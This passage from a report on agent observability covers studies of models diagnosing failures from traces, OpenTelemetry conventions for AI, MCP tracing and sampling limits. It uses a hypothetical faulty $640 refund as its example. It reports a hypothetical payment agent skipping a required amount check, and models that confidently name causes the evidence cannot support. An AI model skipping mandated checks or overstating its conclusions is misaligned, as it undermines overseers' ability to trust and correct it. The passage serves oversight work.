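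A shorter record often worked as well as the full one, or better. Qwen 3.7 Max, the weakest model on the full traces, rose from 40.3% to at least 86.1% when given only four groups of fields. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in a system that uses traces to improve agents. The full trace added noise and cost, but a single step could miss earlier causes. A company could reasonably store a lot of data and show a diagnosing model only part of it.

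The size of these effects probably won't carry over to real logs. All the faults in the main test followed one pattern, and none of the errors began in a tool's arguments, as the error with order 7713 could have. Zhu and Pu also ran the five models on 218 of the natural failures that Chen and colleagues had collected. Accuracy was 9.6% to 24.3% with full traces and zero with the content blanked out. This supports keeping content in logs, but it doesn't support ranking some fields above others.

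The evidence that reasoning text helps explain failures is weaker. When Xu and Gao removed it from the text-game runs, three models' accuracy fell from 56–59% to 11–15%. But the planted errors appeared mainly in that text, so the test probably overstates how much reasoning helps with natural failures. The value of handoff instructions is also uncertain. Removing them from the new method for long runs lowered its score from 28.0% to 24.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

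None of these experiments tested approvals, permissions or rule versions, so they provide no evidence for or against the fields that come first in an authority record.

### Logs that can't settle the question

A model diagnosing a failure may name a cause even when the log doesn't show one. Zhu and Pu tested this with pairs of identical traces whose failures had different causes. The correct response was to say that the evidence was insufficient, which the instructions allowed. When the traces were otherwise detailed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a cause every time, GPT-5.5 did so 87.5% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.4% and Claude Opus 5 12.5%.

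Asking the models to rule out other explanations before naming a cause lowered the last three figures to 38.9%, 13.9% and zero. The instruction made no difference to the other two models, and GPT-5.6 Sol also became more likely to decline to name a cause when the evidence was sufficient. When the traces held very little, none of the models named a cause. A log that looks complete but lacks the field that would identify the cause is the most dangerous, because a manager could receive a confident explanation of the $640 that the evidence doesn't support.

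### How people read agent logs

People's understanding of a trace depends partly on how software displays it. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, gave 20 people with experience of coding agents ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done and where it had gone wrong. Each person saw half of the traces as the ordinary text output of OpenCode, a coding agent, and half as an interactive diagram of the steps. With the text, they answered 76% of questions correctly and took an average of 99.7 seconds per question. With the diagram, they answered 95% correctly and took 44.0 seconds.

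The questions covered portions of real sessions, so the study doesn't show how people would cope with a run of 156 steps. But it suggests that a company can make its existing logs more useful by displaying them better. In interviews for the same project, 12 developers and designers distrusted agents' summaries and preferred records of actions they could verify.

Open-ended diagnosis is harder to score than multiple-choice questions. *DiLLS* (2026), a study of another display tool, notes that a correct answer is difficult to define because a diagnosis depends on the reader's experience and opinions. Its researchers therefore asked participants to support their conclusions with evidence from the run.

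### Whom a benchmark can blame

Most failures in these tests come from tasks with a known goal and a way to check the result, so investigators already know that something went wrong. In a real incident, an agent may finish its task and cause harm along the way. A checker that tested only whether the complaint about order 7713 was settled might pass the run, despite the extra $576 and the emailed invoice.

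The benchmarks also use different rules for assigning responsibility. Suppose the support agent's handoff asked for $640, and the payment agent didn't check the amount against the price of the order, as its instructions required. Under the rule in *LongRCA Bench*, the cause is the handoff, because it introduced an error that nobody repaired. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the cause is the missed check, because the payment agent could still have prevented the failure and was responsible for doing so. If a shop ran one agent and a contractor ran the other, each could blame the other after reading the same complete log.

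Both rules require the answer to be a step in the run and one of the agents or components that took part, so the answer could not be Tom, the person who edited the system prompt, or whoever wrote the planted instruction.

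## Telemetry conventions and the move to a common format

An investigator may have to combine two logs to explain the refund for order 7713, because the support agent and the payment agent could run on software from different makers. If one log holds the model's name under "model" and the other under "llm.model_name", a person can match them by eye for one refund, but a program that searches thousands of runs for only one of those field names will miss the other agent's records. OpenTelemetry is the main attempt to prevent this, and has been developing common field names for AI models and agents since 2024.

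### What a common format settles

A common format has to specify both how records are sent and what they mean. OpenTelemetry's protocol, OTLP, specifies how a program packages a record and sends it to whatever system stores it. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions give each field a name, a type and a definition. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, points out that two teams can send valid OpenTelemetry records and still disagree about what a call to a model means.

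Suppose both of the shop's agents send a field called "tokens", but one counts only the text the model wrote, while the other also counts everything the model read. OTLP would deliver both numbers correctly, but the shop's cost report would still be wrong.

Logs from ordinary web software have agreed meanings. Developers who work separately, in different programming languages, can add logging to different libraries, and OpenTelemetry (2026) notes that a web request still looks like a web request in all of them. A company can then build one search or chart that covers every program it runs. Developers of AI agents have not yet reached this level of agreement.

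### The refund as a trace

The conventions split an agent's run into operations, and each operation gets its own span:

- "invoke_agent" covers everything an agent does for one request.
- "chat" covers one call to a model.
- "retrieval" covers one search of a document collection or database.
- "execute_tool" covers one tool call.

A span's name combines the operation with the agent, model, data source or tool involved. If the support agent also searched the shop's help articles, the trace for order 7713 might look like this, with times in minutes and seconds:

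```
invoke_agent support-agent             0:00–1:31
├── chat model-a                       0:00–0:03
├── execute_tool read_order            0:03–0:04
├── execute_tool read_note             0:04–0:05
├── retrieval help-articles            0:05–0:06
├── chat model-a                       0:06–0:11
├── invoke_agent payment-agent         0:11–1:18
│   ├── chat model-b                   0:11–0:15
│   ├── execute_tool create_refund     1:09–1:11
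│   └── chat model-b                   1:11–1:18
├── chat model-a                       1:18–1:24
├── execute_tool send_email            1:24–1:25
└── chat model-a                       1:25–1:31
```

All 13 spans have the same trace identifier, and the indentation comes from the parent identifiers. The parent of "create_refund" is the payment agent's span, whose parent is the support agent's span.

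Tom's approval doesn't appear. The only sign of it is the 54 seconds between the payment agent's first model call and the refund, and a stalled program would leave the same gap.

Written out with its fields, the refund span would be:

```
execute_tool create_refund
  gen_ai.operation.name        execute_tool
  gen_ai.tool.name             create_refund
  gen_ai.tool.type             function
  gen_ai.tool.call.id          call_0042
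  gen_ai.tool.call.arguments   {"order": "7713", "amount": 64000}   (off by default)
  gen_ai.tool.call.result      {"status": "succeeded"}              (off by default)
```

The OpenTelemetry page on these spans lists no field for the agent or the conversation on a tool call. A reader has to look up the parent span to find out that the payment agent issued the refund, so the refund span is of little use if the parent is missing.

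The refund span also doesn't identify the model call that requested it, because the two are siblings under the payment agent. The identifier "call_0042" would also appear in the model's output, but with text capture off, a reader has to infer the connection from the order of events, which is easy here but harder when an agent runs several tools at once.

### Which fields the conventions require

OpenTelemetry gives each field one of four requirement levels. Software must always record a required field. It must record a conditionally required field when a stated condition holds, usually that the value is available. It should normally record a recommended field, and it records an opt-in field only if someone turns it on.

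| Field | Where it appears | Requirement level |
|---|---|---|
| Operation name | Every span | Required |
| Provider's name | Model calls, agents | Required |
| Requested model | Model calls, agents | Conditionally required |
| Conversation identifier | Model calls, agents | Conditionally required |
| Agent's identifier, name and version | Agents | Conditionally required |
| Type of error | Every span | Conditionally required, if the operation failed |
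| Model that answered | Model calls | Recommended |
| Token counts, temperature, reason for stopping | Model calls | Recommended |
| Tool's name, description and call identifier | Tool calls | Recommended |
| System instructions | Model calls, agents | Opt-in |
| Input and output messages | Model calls, agents | Opt-in |
| Search query and retrieved documents | Retrievals | Opt-in |
| Tool arguments and results | Tool calls | Opt-in |
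| Principal, permission, approval, policy version | Nowhere | No field |

The operation's name is the only field that every tool span must have. A record showing that some tool ran from 1:09 to 1:11, without naming the tool, would meet the requirements, though it would not follow several recommendations.

In Zhu and Pu's experiment, four groups of fields were enough for diagnosis: identity, decision, provenance and the final check's values. A default trace reliably records only identity, so it is limited even for debugging.

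OpenTelemetry's AI conventions have no fields for authority, not even optional ones. None of the 50 current entries in its full list of AI fields records a principal, a permission, an approval or the rule behind a decision. The April 2026 version of the tool-call page has no such fields either. Wang's October overview of newer work mentions operations for planning and memory but not for approvals. OpenTelemetry's general conventions for other software include a user identifier, which could hold a code for Maya but wouldn't show what she was allowed to do.

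A company can add its own fields, such as "shop.approval.id", which its staff would understand but a contractor's software could not interpret. A common format should solve this problem.

### Tracing a call through MCP

If the finance team runs the refund service as an MCP server, the agent's software and the server will start separate traces by default. Greptime describes this as the main observability problem that came with MCP's rapid spread in 2025.

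The remedy is for the agent's software to send its trace identifiers along with the request, in a part of the message called "_meta". It writes them in a format that web software already uses, W3C Trace Context:

```
00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The first two characters give the format's version. The long value after them is the trace identifier, and the shorter one identifies the span making the call. The final "01" means that the caller is keeping its own record. The server then creates a span with the same trace identifier and puts it under the caller's span, so "create_refund" in the refund trace would gain a child span showing the finance team's side of the call.

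The Model Context Protocol's maintainers have accepted a proposal that documents this practice, which the protocol's C# software development kit and other implementations already followed. A Docker package for Go works the same way, according to documentation on pkg.go.dev (2026).

An agent framework and an MCP library may both record the same call. Under the conventions, the MCP library should check for an existing tool span and add its details to it, such as the session and method, instead of creating a duplicate.

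As with MCP's long-running tasks, a tool's failure is easy to miss. According to OpenObserve, the server can report the failure with an "isError" marker inside a response that is successful at the protocol level. Logging code that checks only the protocol-level status would record a refused refund as a success.

The protocol also had its own logging format, which sorted messages by severity and had no natural link to spans. According to groundcover, which sells monitoring software, that format is now deprecated in favour of existing tools.

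### Versions, and a status that some pages get wrong

OpenTelemetry set up its generative AI group in April 2024. Its early output was modest, and OpenTelemetry's version 1.27 treated a request to a model as a single span. Most of what an agent's log needs arrived later:

| Version | Main changes for AI |
|---|---|
| 1.27 and 1.28 (mid-2024) | Model calls, with little for tools or agents |
| 1.37 (mid-2025) | New structure for messages; "provider name" replaces "system" |
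| 1.38 | Records for evaluation scores; tool definitions |
| 1.39 | MCP |
| 1.40 | Retrieval spans; cached tokens |
| 1.41 (by May 2026) | Tool's name in the span's name; reasoning tokens; separate spans for local and remote agents |
| 1.42 (June 2026) | AI and MCP conventions move to a separate repository |

Some changes removed information. After the split between local and remote agents, OpenTelemetry's list of fields for a remote agent's span no longer includes the model that answered. That makes sense for an agent that calls several models, since each call has its own span, but a customer who never receives those inner spans would have no standard place to find the model's name.

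The separate repository lets the AI conventions change on their own schedule. The OpenTelemetry (2026) project created it on May 5, and by May 22 it held 123 open issues (reported problems and proposed changes). Of the old pages, OpenTelemetry's *Moved* is now a notice linking to the new location, and OpenTelemetry's *MCP* marks its fields as moved. Readers who see the old fields listed as deprecated could wrongly conclude that OpenTelemetry has abandoned them.

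The conventions are not stable. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* lists their status as "Development", which means names and structures can still change. According to Wang, the new repository carried the same label and had no official release as of August 21, 2026. Business Tech Navigator incorrectly reports that the group has released a stable specification there. The confusion may come partly from OpenTelemetry's graduation in 2026 to its parent foundation's highest maturity level, which applies to the project as a whole. Each set of field names has its own status.

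Old and new formats exist side by side. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing logging libraries that use version 1.36 or earlier of its conventions to keep sending the old fields by default and offer the newest ones through a setting, so that customers' charts don't suddenly break. But if a shop with two agents changed the setting for only one, a search for "provider name" would find only that agent's records.

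For an organization that keeps records for five years, the safest course is to store the version of the conventions with every record. Otherwise, someone reading a 2026 record in 2031 would have to work out which definition of each field applied when it was written.

### How far the tools have converged

Support for the conventions has grown quickly. Greptime reports that Datadog was one of the first commercial monitoring services to read the fields introduced in version 1.37 and later. It also cites an Elastic survey in which 89% of production users of OpenTelemetry called vendors' compliance with it "critical" or "very important". Elastic sells monitoring software that works with OpenTelemetry, so it has an interest in that answer.

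Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic added trace export to its developer platform as a public beta in October 2026. The export covers direct calls to the models, Anthropic's software kits and its Managed Agents. It matters most for Managed Agents, because a customer whose agent runs on Anthropic's servers has no scaffold in which to install logging code.

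Rival formats exist because companies needed one before OpenTelemetry offered one. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) reports that projects such as OpenInference, OpenLLMetry and Langtrace each created their own field names in 2023 and early 2024. In early 2026, OpenLLMetry began renaming its fields to match the OpenTelemetry standard, but it still sends the old names too.

Groves, an engineer at Datadog, ranked the software that says it produces OpenTelemetry records by how closely it follows the conventions. Some of the problems would affect anyone reading a record of the refund:

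| Software | What Groves found in May 2026 | Likely effect on the refund record |
|---|---|---|
| OpenInference and Langfuse | They replace the standard names with their own | A search by standard name finds nothing |
| Vercel AI SDK | It mainly uses its own names, with some standard ones | Some fields appear, and others seem to be missing |
| OpenLIT | It attaches tool calls to the parent span as fields | The refund has no start time, end time or status of its own |
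| Spring AI | It uses the right names but sends every value as text | Totals are wrong or fail until somebody converts the numbers |
| OpenTelemetry's own Python packages | They send an older version's fields unless a setting is on | The record lacks the newer fields |

Groves jokingly calls the ranking "personal" and "totally objective", and Datadog competes with some of the companies on it. Any of these tools may have changed since May. Groves concludes optimistically that agent frameworks such as Pydantic AI, Microsoft's Agent Framework and AWS's Strands now follow the newer conventions closely without an add-on.

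Translating between formats loses information when one format has a category that the other lacks. OpenInference, for example, has a type of span for guardrails, the checks that screen what goes into or comes out of a model. OpenTelemetry's list had nine AI operations when it moved, none of them a guardrail check. A translator would have to drop the label or file the check under something else, such as a tool call. If the shop had a guardrail that checked for unusual refunds, an auditor might not recognize its result after translation.

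Mismatched field names cause failures that are easy to miss. Groves warns that a chart that queries a field under the wrong name shows zero and reports no error. An engineer might notice a day with zero tokens, but an auditor who searches for large refunds and gets an empty list has less reason to suspect a problem.

A log can also record the same call twice. This may happen if a company added a logging wrapper before its framework had built-in support and now runs both. Two spans for one $640 refund look like two refunds unless both carry the tool call's identifier, which the conventions recommend but don't require.

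According to Groves, many companies write their own production logging instead of using a framework or wrapper, and the quality ranges from perfect to wildly wrong.

Critics also complain about the pace. In *OTel Isn't Going Well (And I Made A Spreadsheet About It)*, Duggan (2026) describes OpenTelemetry as a whole, not only its AI work, as full of "experimental" labels, with several ways to do the same task and long discussions of field names. Duggan now asks a lot of questions before recommending it to small teams, but credits the project with staying neutral between vendors even though they employ most of its maintainers. Competitors take a long time to agree on what a field means, and it is hard to see how a faster process would keep them all involved.

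### Agents that write the logging code

Every new agent framework needs code that turns its activity into standard records, and somebody has to update that code whenever the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (November 12, 2026) describes a trial in which a team of AI agents does much of this work.

The agents inspect a framework, propose a plan for where to attach the logging code, and write it. A program called Weaver then checks the resulting records against the conventions, and engineers review both the plan and the code. The Weaver check matters because, as Groves describes, AI models tend to copy whatever is most common, and most existing logging code predates version 1.37, so a model left to itself will probably write the old format.

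Checking a log against the conventions can catch a misspelled field or a number sent as text, but not a false record. Logging code could pass the check while marking every MCP response as a success, including those with "isError". To catch that, somebody has to run a tool that is certain to fail and confirm that the log shows a failure. A similar test, with a call that needs a person's approval, would show that the approval leaves no record.

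If this approach works, standard records will take much less work to produce, and teams will lose their main excuse for odd in-house formats. Agents would also be writing the code that tracks agents, so engineers should review it more carefully than they would an ordinary feature.

### Formats for other readers

There are alternatives to OpenTelemetry as a common format, because a trace doesn't suit every reader. People who test and train agents often want the whole conversation in one file. The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format, which the Harbor testing framework uses, stores a run step by step, with the messages, tool calls and their results. It is closer than a default trace to the complete record that Ezell and colleagues want.

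Security teams use event schemas such as the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, which has shared names for events like logins and changes to permissions. Such a schema could suit records of who had access to what better than a trace would. The shop would still have to link the security event to the refund, for example by copying the trace identifier into the event.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have also been working on ISO/IEC 24970, a general standard for logging by AI systems. It could help companies that have to keep logs under the EU's AI Act, but it is less likely to settle details such as what to call a tool's arguments, which OpenTelemetry has already started to standardize.

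### Whether a debugging format can serve accountability

A sample of traces that is good enough for engineers can be useless to an investigator. If the shop keeps one trace in ten, its engineers can still see that refunds take two seconds. But an investigator who needs the trace for order 7713 has only a 10% chance of finding it.

Sampling also weakens the comparison between prompt versions. Under version 8, 3 of the 90 refunds were larger than the order's price. A one-in-ten sample would hold about nine of those refunds. The chance that it missed all three errors is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the edited prompt would most likely look harmless.

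The usual methods of selective sampling don't help much. Software often decides whether to keep a trace when the first span starts, and OpenTelemetry's conventions list a few fields that libraries should supply by then, including the operation, the provider and the requested model. At that point nobody knows whether a refund will follow or how large it will be. A company can instead wait until the run ends and keep every trace that contains an error or took unusually long. But the $640 refund returned a success, so its trace would still have only a one-in-ten chance of being kept. A rule that keeps every trace with a risky action would work better, provided someone writes it before the incident.

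Some records are lost accidentally, since logging software typically discards them when its queue fills up so that monitoring doesn't slow down or stop the program. The Docker package for MCP follows the same principle, and its functions do nothing if telemetry is off. This is sensible for a tool that looks up the weather but not for one that makes payments.

Optional fields cause a similar problem. Two companies can both follow the conventions even if one records the tool's name, the agent's version and the model that answered, and the other leaves out all three. An auditor can't recover the missing information afterwards.

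The same field can also mean different things in two tools, even when both follow the definitions. OpenTelemetry gives the example of an evaluation score of 1, which could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another. The provider's name is only the software's best guess. Many companies' models accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a log could name OpenAI as the provider of another company's model.

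Token counts vary too. Under the conventions, the input total should include text the provider had cached from earlier requests, but Anthropic's count of input tokens excludes it. For a call with 50,000 cached tokens and 1,000 new ones, a library that follows the conventions would record 51,000, while one that copies Anthropic's count would record 1,000. This would only distort a budget, but if a contract limited how much an agent could read, compliance might depend on the same figure.

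Traces still have some value as evidence despite these problems. A trace shows the order and time of events and which agent called which, and no list of approvals contains all of that. The more promising arrangement is to keep a separate audit record for each consequential action, exempt from sampling, and to include the trace and span identifiers in it. For order 7713, the audit record would hold the $640, Maya's limit and what Tom saw, and an investigator could use the identifiers to find the payment agent's model calls. The link works only while the monitoring service keeps the trace.
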